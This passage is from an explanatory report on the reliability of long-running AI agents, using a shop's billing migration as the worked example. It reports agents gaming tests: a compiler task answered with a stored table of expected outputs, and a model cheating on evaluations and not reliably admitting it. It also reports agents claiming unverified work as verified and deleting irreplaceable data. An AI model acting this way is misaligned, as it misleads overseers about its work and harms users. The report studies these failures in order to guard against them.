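Allowing more attempts doesn't help, since the formula doesn't contain the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. They had models solve short programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, and used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model,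 the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was great enough, it was better not to try at all. Later attempts are riskier because a model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, which leaves mostly problems it is likely to get wrong.

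The same would happen in a long run. Suppose 95% of the migration's steps are easy for the agent, with a 1% chance of error per attempt, and 5% are hard, with a 90% chance. The tests again catch 55% of errors. Of the work that passes on the first attempt, 2.5% is wrong. That share rises to 57% for work that passes on the second attempt and about 80% for work that passes on the third or later. The shop could therefore record how many attempts each step took to identify the work most likely to be wrong.

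Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. When a component produces an error, the system can retry in case the fault was temporary, or switch the component off. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, found that retrying can make the whole system less reliable unless error detection is nearly perfect. If the fault persists, the component's next error may go undetected, and that risk can outweigh the benefit of keeping the component.

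Iyengar extends the analysis to verifiers that also reject correct work. As attempts increase, the success rate still levels off at the share of accepted work that is correct. A model can find right answers much more often than they are chosen. On competition mathematics problems, thousands of attempts by Llama-3-8B included at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

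Iyengar also measured how often HumanEval's original tests accept a wrong program, for 17 models. The share rose steadily with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is a share of all wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured wrong programs as a share of all accepted ones, so the two findings are compatible even though they seem opposed. Suppose a weak model gets 20 of 100 programs right and the tests accept 5% of its wrong ones. The tests then accept 24 programs, of which four (17%) are wrong. If a strong model gets 90 right and the tests accept 30% of its wrong ones, they accept 93 programs, of which three (3%) are wrong. The strong model's accepted programs are more reliable even though the tests catch a smaller share of its errors.

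In the run-length formula, the detection rate c can therefore fall when the error rate p falls. A better model tends to eliminate the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors but the tests miss twenty times as large a share of them, which is about the difference between Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, twice as many errors survive. So the staff should measure c again whenever they change the agent. Iyengar found that verifiers which give a score can largely avoid the problem if the pass mark is reset for each model, which isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. Only nine did when the pass mark was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

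### Why small gaps dominate in very reliable systems

The belief that coverage decides reliability comes from fault-tolerant hardware, where it is often true. The coverage factor, which is the probability that a system recovers given that a fault has occurred, comes from a 1969 paper by Bouricius, Carter and Schneider on self-repairing computers, cited in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993). Recovery requires both detecting the fault and handling it, so the coverage factor corresponds to the product cr, not c alone.

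*Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Wu) applies the idea to an aircraft. One part of its flight controls has four identical computers, any one of which can do the job. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the system always recovered from a failure, it would lose control of that part only when all four computers failed, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. But the system handles the first failure correctly only 99.2% of the time. The chance of a first failure is about 4 in 10,000, and the system mishandles 0.8% of those, so the chance of a mishandled first failure is about 3 in a million. That is tens of billions of times more likely than losing all four computers, so nearly all the risk comes from mishandled first failures.

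The gap matters so much because spare computers make every other cause of failure extremely rare. Wu also varied how often the aircraft recovers from damage to a control surface. The probability of losing control was about 10⁻¹⁰ with perfect recovery and 10⁻⁶ with 85% recovery, which exceeds the design limit of 10⁻⁷. Cutting the computers for each control surface from four to three slightly improved reliability. Each additional computer can also fail in a way the system mishandles, and when coverage is imperfect, this added risk can outweigh the benefit of another spare.

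An agent has no equivalent of the spare computer, so the model that made an error usually has to fix it when a test catches it. Suppose the tests catch 99% of errors (c) and the agent repairs 90% of those (r). Out of 1,000 errors, the tests miss 10 and the agent fails to repair 99 of the 990 they catch. Missed errors are less than a tenth of the 109 that remain. The hardware result applies to agents only where repair is almost perfect. A team that relies on it without measuring r could spend months on tests that hardly lengthen the run.

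Very high coverage is also hard to demonstrate. Arlat and colleagues tested a network of four computers by forcing wrong signals onto the pins of its chips. In the final design, 4,019 of these faults took effect and the network failed to tolerate 18, which gives a coverage of 99.55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.34% to 99.70%. The share of faults not tolerated could therefore be anywhere from 0.30% to 0.66%. Because the run-length formula depends on that share, even a test with four thousand faults would leave n uncertain by a factor of about two.

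The shop's estimates are much rougher. If its tests catch 18 of 30 known errors and the shop finds six errors in 600 steps, the formula gives 13 steps with perfect repair. The unfavorable ends of both confidence intervals give 4 steps, and the favorable ends give 51. To show with 95% confidence that c is at least 97.4%, the staff would have to try about 115 errors, and the tests would have to catch all of them.

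### Where the assumptions fail

With no verifier, the formula can predict quite well how many chains of steps will be completed without error. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. They first measured an error rate of 4.9% per step on separate examples, which implies that 44.8% of chains should be entirely correct. In the test, 51 of 100 chains were entirely correct, a difference within sampling error. However, the error rate per step varied sharply with the numbers involved.

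The calculation still works when q varies between steps, if the staff know which steps are riskier. They can replace nq with the sum of each step's q and stop the run when the total reaches 0.0513. Suppose 190 of the migration's steps are routine, with a surviving-error rate of 0.01% each, and 10 involve tax or refund rules, with a rate of 0.3% each. The total is 0.049, so the agent could do all 200 steps within the 5% limit, but those 10 steps account for more than half of the allowed total. If the staff estimated q from routine steps alone, they would set n far too high.

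Differences between whole jobs are harder to handle, because the staff may not know which kind of job they have. Suppose the rate of surviving errors averages 0.1% per step, but is 0.02% for half of all migrations and 0.18% for the other half. A run of 51 steps leaves an error about 5% of the time across all migrations, but 1% of the time for an easy migration and nearly 9% for a hard one. The formula therefore gives too large an n for a hard job, even though it is about right on average.

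The formula also makes n too large if errors become more frequent during a run, or if the staff measured p on shorter jobs. An eightfold increase in p, like the one Qwen3-8B showed on longer arithmetic tasks, cuts n to an eighth. If errors become less frequent during a run, n is too small.

When some errors cause others and the staff count them all, the formula gives too short a run. Wang and colleagues recommend a model in which the risk depends on what has happened so far, but only the first surviving error affects the chance of a clean run. If the staff counted five errors for every original mistake, p is five times too high and the safe run is five times as long as the formula gives. They should estimate p only from steps that build on correct work. The chain of errors still affects how much damage a bad run does.

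The last assumption is that any surviving error makes the run a failure. If only one surviving error in ten matters, the safe run is ten times longer. But the shop accepts a one in five chance of a misaligned column during a run, and only a one in a thousand chance of a double charge. Suppose surviving errors arise at 0.1% per step, half of them are misaligned columns and one in 200 is a double charge. The limit on misaligned columns would allow a run of 446 steps, but the limit on double charges allows only 200, even though double charges are a hundred times rarer.

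## Checking during the run and undoing what went wrong

The run-length formula accounts for whether a check catches an error but not when. Timing also matters. For example, the rounding error in the billing migration takes one line to repair at step 61 but far more work once the invoices have gone out.

Wang and colleagues therefore include deadlines in their definition of coverage. Each requirement has a time by which its check must run, and a later check counts as missing. Suppose the shop's suite checks 36 of the 40 requirements, but six of those checks run overnight, after the agent has emailed the invoices they cover. Coverage is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, instead of 90%.

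### How an error spreads while nobody catches it

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often one error follows another, using runs in which people had labeled every step right or wrong. Software-engineering agents got the next step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of the difference may arise because hard parts of a task cause several separate errors in a row. Even so, an error that goes uncaught for a few steps will often be followed by others.

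Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never removed, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing permanently. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% do.

In this model, the agent removes five out of six errors before they do permanent damage, because at each step an error is five times as likely to be removed as to cause permanent failure. If slower checking cut the chance of removal to 5% per step, only half would be removed in time. The numbers are invented, but the model shows why a check that eventually catches every error may still be too slow.

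### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several AI models work on a task together. For each run, Claude recorded where the error that caused the failure entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded. All but seven of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research and web-search questions.

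In the Who&When runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In a 200-step job, an error made around step 36 would become visible around step 170.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In 60 (88%), they either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one run, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The migration agent similarly dismissed the one-cent differences as noise at step 120.

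An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), and agents responded in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so they returned to the same loop.

Detecting errors without repairing them doesn't increase how long an agent can safely run unattended. With an error rate of 1%, the shop's run would stay at five steps even with perfect tests. A warning that stops the run and alerts a person can still prevent harm, but the agent is then no longer running unattended.

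The study sampled only failed runs, so it doesn't show that agents never repair their mistakes. A run in which the agent fixed its error in time would probably have succeeded and been left out. Rahman, Kim and colleagues included successful runs and found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The share was 72% for software-engineering agents and 19% for computer-use agents. In their reasoning, the software-engineering agents overlooked the mistake 76% of the time, but failing tests and error messages exposed it anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback to confirm that a fix had worked.

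With these shares as rough values for cr, the share of errors the agent gets rid of, a five-step run becomes 18 steps for the software-engineering agents and six for the computer-use agents. Both figures are probably too high, since a run can also succeed because the mistake didn't matter. Rahman, Kim and colleagues treat the comparison between the two kinds of work as only indicative.

The evidence from the 95 runs has other limitations. Claude read each run knowing that it had failed, which made contrary evidence easier to recognize than it was for the agent partway through. Wang and colleagues report no human check of Claude's records, although in 59% of the Who&When runs Claude placed the error within one step of the decisive mistake marked by human annotators. The two collections date from 2025, so current agents may make better use of evidence.

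Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, a content filter shut down the coordinating model. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Tests of the agents' steps would miss this, but a simple check that the final answer came from an agent would catch it.

### When going back helps

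Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to a saved state from before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the other four, the error had reached state that the agents shared, which restoring one agent would not have corrected.

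If the agent mistyped the shop's tax formula at step 60, going back to step 59 will probably fix it, but if the agent mistakenly plans to round once per invoice, it will write the same code again. It therefore needs to know why its last attempt failed. AgentRewind, a system that Wang and colleagues cite, restores the agent's context and environment together and adds information about the earlier attempt.

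Wang and colleagues explain their method using the run, not one of the 95, in which an agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner". The error began when the agent chose to rename an account instead of searching the directory for the right person. Two later screens showed evidence of the mistake, but nothing flagged it. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed and the message in the wrong person's inbox. A rule that blocked changes to the user directory would have prevented the renaming.

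Claude also judged which controls could have helped with each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have helped in 74% of runs. Setting the task's goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start could have helped in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them could have helped in 43%. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages show where a control might help, not how many failures it would prevent.

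### Finding the first mistake

Going back far enough requires knowing where the run went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues counted a step as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best found it in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time, so going back a few extra steps would make up for many near misses.

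Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but the judges had strong biases. On software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but also flagged about 55% of the correct runs, so a judge like it would often send an agent back to redo good work. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the correct runs but caught only 32% of the failures.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, to do better. Scout reads a finished run as a series of thoughts, actions and results, marks each step as right or wrong, and gives the first step marked wrong as its answer. Most steps in a run are right, so a model can score high accuracy by approving every step. To prevent this, the training reward for a failed run multiplied the share of right steps that Scout recognized by the share of wrong steps it caught. Approving every step therefore earned no reward, whereas averaging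 the two shares would have given it half the maximum. On runs it had not been trained on, Scout located the first mistake more often than the larger models did.

The measured gain comes instead from taking several finished attempts at each task and keeping the one Scout rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this solved 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 78.0% and 75.6%, although single attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash already reached 76.8%. On BixBench, which tests biological data analysis, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

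Choosing among finished attempts doesn't help once an attempt has affected the outside world. If the shop ran five migrations and kept the best, it would have to make sure that the other four had not emailed any customers. Rahman, Kim and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also stop a run at its first mistake, but they did not test this. Judging a run partway through would be harder than judging a finished one, because the verifier can't yet check the outcome.

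### Checking the path as well as the result

Many automatic checks cover only the final state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks that compares the database at the end of each run with the correct one. This kind of check is precise and doesn't penalize an agent for reaching the correct state by an unexpected route. For 30 of the tasks, a judge also assesses the agent's final reply, because the database can't show whether the reply was right.

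It can also miss most violations of business rules, as Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgenTest*. They tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They collected rules from the agents' instructions, the descriptions of their tools, and a model's general knowledge of such businesses. For each rule, they set up a situation in which it applied, had a simulated customer make a request, and checked the messages, tool calls and database.

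In one example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. At the end, the database looks exactly as it would if Bob had asked.

Agents running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of the 551 rules, and agents running on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121. Even a perfect check of the final database would miss the violations in about 60% of the runs that had one. In roughly two-thirds of those missed runs, the database had not changed at all.

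That figure comes from a deliberate search for broken rules, so it may not describe agents' errors in general. When the simulated customers behaved straightforwardly, the DeepSeek agents broke only six rules. The other violations appeared when customers did things like confirm a change before hearing its details.

Checking the agent's path also has weaknesses. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a check that compares the names of the tools an agent called with an expected list. Strict mode requires an exact match, so it would reject an agent that made one harmless extra lookup. Relaxed mode requires the expected calls in order but allows others between them. Developers can also forbid certain tools or forbid calling one twice. None of this would protect Bob, because looking up a reservation and adding a bag are the right calls in the right order. To protect him, the check would have to compare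 the reservation's owner with the person asking.

Such comparisons are often easy to automate. In the tests with straightforward customers, 85% of the checks that Quan and colleagues used were fixed rules about tool calls and data. They point out that the same rules could run inside the tools, where they would block a wrong action before it happened. A check of the final state can only detect it afterwards. Somebody still has to think of the rule, though, and half of the rules the DeepSeek agents broke were not in their instructions or tool descriptions.

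Testing one rule at a time can also miss errors that occur only in longer jobs. Other testing methods found a few violations that AgenTest missed, mostly in conversations where the customer wanted several things. An agent might follow the refund rule when a customer asks only for a refund, but break it when the customer also wants to rebook a flight.

### How often to check and save

Supercomputer operators have long had to decide how often to save a job in progress. A calculation can run for days on a hundred thousand components, and a memory fault can corrupt it without any sign. If the machine saves its state after such a fault, restoring that state also restores the corrupted data. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2018) solves this by running a check immediately before each save. The machine saves its state only if the check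 passes, and otherwise returns to the last verified state and redoes the work.

Frequent checks take time, but long gaps between them mean that each error wastes more work. With one check and one save per interval, the total cost is lowest when the interval is about

√(average gap between errors × cost of one check and save)

Suppose the migration agent errs on 1% of its steps, so errors are 100 steps apart on average, and that running the test suite and saving takes as long as one step. The best interval between checks is then √(100 × 1), or 10 steps. The table shows how long the 200-step migration would take with other intervals, assuming the tests catch every error and retried steps have the same 1% chance of error.

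| Steps between checks | Chance that an interval must be redone | Expected length of the migration, in steps' worth of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 404 |
| 5 | 5% | 252 |
| 10 | 10% | 243 |
| 20 | 18% | 257 |
| 50 | 39% | 337 |
| 200 | 87% | 1,500 |

Checking at any interval from 5 to 20 steps is nearly as good as checking every 10. Checking only at the end is far worse, because the agent would have to redo the whole migration about six or seven times.

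Saving code usually takes much less time than testing it, so the shop could save after every step and test after every tenth. When the tests fail, it can look for the last good save by testing the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes three or four runs of the suite, after which the agent redoes five or six steps on average instead of ten. Overall, the work is shortened by only about one step's worth of time. Aupy and colleagues likewise found that saving more often than checking is worthwhile only when a save takes far less time than a check.

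Two of the method's assumptions are doubtful for agents. The first is that repeating the work will fix an error. A supercomputer that repeats a calculation will probably get it right, because memory faults are random, but an agent with a faulty plan may fail again. Aupy and colleagues also assume that the check misses nothing. If the shop's tests catch 90% of errors, there is an 18% chance that at least one error gets past them during the migration and into a saved state that everyone believes is good. Testing more often would not reduce this chance, only the work lost to errors that the tests do catch. The shop should therefore keep some older saves in case an error that the tests missed is found later.

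A check that runs many times must also leave the work unchanged. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading program that reset the database, ran the correct solution to get the expected result, and never restored the agent's version. As a result, a failed run that was graded twice failed the database check the first time and passed it the second.

### What a saved state cannot restore

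Restoring a saved state undoes changes to code, files and test databases, but it doesn't unsend an email or return a payment. It can also lead the agent to send either one again, because the restored agent has no memory of having sent it. Wang and colleagues cite *Safe to Resume?*, in which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five agent frameworks and showed that restoring an agent could lead it to pay twice.

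A payment can also happen twice when nothing has been restored. If the connection drops after the agent requests a refund, the refund may or may not have gone through. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks that tested for such repeats. On UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. On LIMBO, leading models repeated a change that was still in progress, or that arrived a second time, in 56% to 74% of cases.

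The usual protection is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. On LIMBO, this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. But agents write each request afresh, so if the software computes the key from the request's text, a second attempt with slightly different wording gets a different key, and the customer gets a second refund. The key should instead identify the refund itself, for example by combining the order number with the return number.

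Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes software that records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. An agent that crashed after ordering parts would find the order in the record and move on to waiting for the delivery. This protects against crashes but not mistakes, because the software records wrong orders as well as right ones. Anyone who restores an earlier state to fix an error also has to keep the record of payments made since then, or the agent may make them again.

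Delaying outside effects is safer than trying to reverse them. Wang and colleagues cite Cordon, a system that holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. With an outbox, the migration agent could write the month's invoices at step 190 and keep working, and the shop could still discard them before they were sent.

### Which actions need approval first

An action needs a person's approval beforehand if nobody can undo it and no fixed rule can tell whether it is right. The shop might sort the migration's actions like this:

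| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Change code or the test database | Yes, from a saved state | Tests every 10 steps |
| Delete the old invoice files | Only if a copy exists | The agent can delete only files that a program has already backed up |
| Refund a customer | Only by asking for the money back | Unique key and a fixed limit, with approval for larger amounts |
| Change a user's account | Yes, but not what people did in the meantime | Blocked, since the job doesn't require it |
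| Email the month's invoices | No | Outbox, comparison with the old service, then approval |

Agents can't be relied on to recognize these actions themselves. Rahman, Kim and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, and none was necessary for the task. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The benchmark scored one run as solved even though the agent had run out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

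A list of dangerous commands wouldn't be enough either, because a search for suspicious patterns in the text missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Limiting the agent's permissions is more dependable, because an agent without access to the experiment's directory can't delete it, whatever command it uses.

Approval catches errors only if the approver has enough information to spot them. A manager who glances at a few of the invoices at step 190 will not notice that one is a cent too low. The shop should show the manager every difference between the new invoices and those the old service would have produced.

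This comparison can be worth running even if it is much slower than the ordinary tests. Suppose surviving errors arise at 0.1% per step, so by step 190 there is a 17% chance the work contains at least one. If the comparison takes as long as 10 steps and has a 60% chance of exposing a problem when there is one, it will expose a problem in about one migration in ten. It is then worth running if the harm to the shop from sending out wrong invoices would be greater than about 100 steps' worth of work.

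The approval should apply only to the exact invoices the manager saw. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may change something between the check and the action. If the migration agent regenerates the invoices at step 195, the outbox should reject the earlier approval and request a new one.

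## When the agent works towards passing the checks

The shop estimates its detection rate from old mistakes, which were accidental. During a run, the agent sees which tests fail and changes the code until they pass, so any remaining errors are ones the tests miss. The estimated rate will therefore usually overstate how well the tests protect the shop.

Selecting for the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose the suite has 100 tests and one of them expects the wrong tax, like those the agent wrote at step 150. Every correct version of the tax function passes 99 tests, while a version that rounds in the wrong place passes all 100. If a program asks the agent for 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep that wrong version even if the other 49 are correct. Retrying until a check passes also lets errors through, but if each attempt is independent, the mix of errors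 that get through stays the same. But an agent that learns from failed tests, or a model trained on test results, moves towards errors that pass.

Researchers use the term reward hacking for passing a check by means that do not accomplish the task. If the agent does this on a share h of its steps, surviving errors arise at a rate of about

q = p(1 − cr) + h

With an error rate of 1%, a detection rate of 90% and perfect repair, the shop's run is 51 steps long when h is zero and 26 when h is 0.1%. With h at 0.1%, the run would be only 51 steps long even if the suite caught every accidental error.

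### Programs that pass the visible tests

In *SpecBench*, published in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues had agents build 30 programs from scratch, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked. Each visible test exercised one feature. After the agent finished, the researchers ran held-out tests that it had never seen and that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a held-out test would do all three in one query. The specification required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

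Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the held-out ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding tool, the gap between the two pass rates averaged 43 to 48 percentage points. Gaps were also larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so length is a poor predictor of the gap on any single job.

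The longer programs also had far fewer visible tests for their size.

| Length of reference program | Tasks | Average length | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 lines | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 lines | 66 | 5 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 lines | 54 | 1 |

A team that gives an agent a longer job without adding tests would create the same imbalance. A suite of about 50 tests can exercise only a small part of what a 45,000-line program does, although the number of tests per line doesn't measure the share of bugs the tests catch.

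One of the largest gaps came from an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent worked out the correct outputs for the visible tests in advance and stored them in a table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

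Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added.

### What longer search did

The agents improved their programs over many steps, but taking more steps did not reliably close the gap. For Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the worst gaps often did too. The typical gap stayed roughly flat only with a method that always continued from the best version so far.

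An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, found a stronger effect. Agents had to speed up 43 small pieces of code that run on graphics processors. The agents could measure how fast each piece ran alone, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a complete AI model. The share of pieces that ran faster alone but didn't speed up training rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Some of that increase may have occurred simply because agents with more steps got more pieces to run faster alone.

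The team also asked agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. Of four ways of scheduling these reviews, two cut the rate of reward hacking on the graphics tasks from 79% to about 60%, and two didn't help. On a separate set of ten optimization problems, one of the two successful schedules raised the rate from 44% to 65%.

### Reward hacking or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap, but an agent that never tried to game the tests would have a gap too. If each feature works in 90% of situations and features fail independently, the program passes only 59% of held-out tests that combine five features. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. The effect of length is also hard to separate from that of difficulty, since an operating system kernel is both longer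 and harder to write than a parser.

A direct test would have the same model write each program with and without access to the visible tests. The closest experiment in *SpecBench* added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work but had lacked feedback. But that task had only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, probably because the combinations were too hard for the agents.

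Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developer had checked it with an established suite of over 900 valid programs, all of which it compiled correctly. In *SpecBench*, it passed 98% of the visible tests and 83% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. This probably happened because nobody had checked how it handled invalid programs, rather than because of cheating or lack of skill, since it handled over 97% of the valid combinations correctly.

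The cause of a surviving error makes no difference to how long a run can be, but it does affect what the shop should do next. A better model may handle combinations that were too hard for the old one, but it won't necessarily fix a gap in the tests. The models in *SpecBench* date from early 2026 or before, so current agents probably have smaller gaps on the same tasks.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

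Reward hacking also distorts estimates of how often an agent errs. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended mostly on how it treated the cheating runs.

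| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The usual rule counts cheating runs as failures, so it treats Sol as unable to do tasks that it might have completed honestly. Excluding those runs removes all the data on several long tasks, and may overstate Sol's ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

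If the agent is equally likely to make an error at every point in a task, the figures in the first and last rows imply error rates that differ by a factor of at least 24. A team that estimates its agent's error rate only from passed tests is in effect using the last row.

These were difficult test tasks, and serious misbehavior seems much rarer in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites OpenAI's documentation, which says that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI staff. At that rate, the chance of at least one such act in 20 tasks is about 5%.

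Newer models may behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond what it is authorized to do when a task is difficult or impossible. The older model, Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, and Astra never did. This was a single test by the model's developer. Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its cybersecurity evaluations that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably report it when asked.

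### Training a model against a check

Pressure to pass is strongest during training, when developers reward a model for passing and adjust it after each round of attempts. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models argue that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. They judge a verifier by three qualities:

- Scalability: it is cheap enough to run on every attempt.
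- Faithfulness: it reflects what the user wants.
- Robustness: it stays accurate on varied work and when a model is trained against it.

According to the team, existing verifiers usually lack scalability, faithfulness or robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check little of what users want. Models used as judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't examine millions of attempts.

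In its main experiment, the team trained two versions of a model to fix software issues. One learned from test results alone. For the other, a monitor also read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The total pass rate is the sum of the team's figures for passes with and without a shortcut.

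| Benchmark | Training | Passed by a shortcut | Passed without one | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests only | 41.4% | 36.5% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests and monitor | 0.7% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Average of three versions of SWE-bench | Tests only | 28.6% | 40.2% | 68.8% |
| Average of three versions of SWE-bench | Tests and monitor | 0.6% | 60.5% | 61.1% |

Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training even as the share of honest passes fell sharply. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the worse model.

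The same monitor produced these scores, so any shortcut missing from its list counts as an honest pass, and the true rate of shortcuts after training may be well above 0.6%. The experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it shows that monitoring helped, but not that a monitor with a fixed list would have stopped working.

A second experiment shows more directly how a fixed judge can fail. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team replaced this judge with one that clicked through each page in a browser. The model then did better on new tasks, and its code stayed about the same length.

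For whole programs, the team used an agent as the evaluator. Early versions often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired the program before grading it. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four programs from 58% to 67%, but adding further detail lowered the share to 60%. Using the evaluator to filter training data gave a modest benefit. A model trained on 9,139 examples it approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples and 24.8 for about twice as many unfiltered ones.

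We find the general claim plausible for tests and judging models, but too strong as a claim about every kind of verifier. A sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs however long a model trains against it. The shop's agent is also under less optimization pressure than a model in training, because its weights don't change during the migration. But it may have picked up habits in training that the shop's tests don't detect.

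### Cheating that spreads between agents

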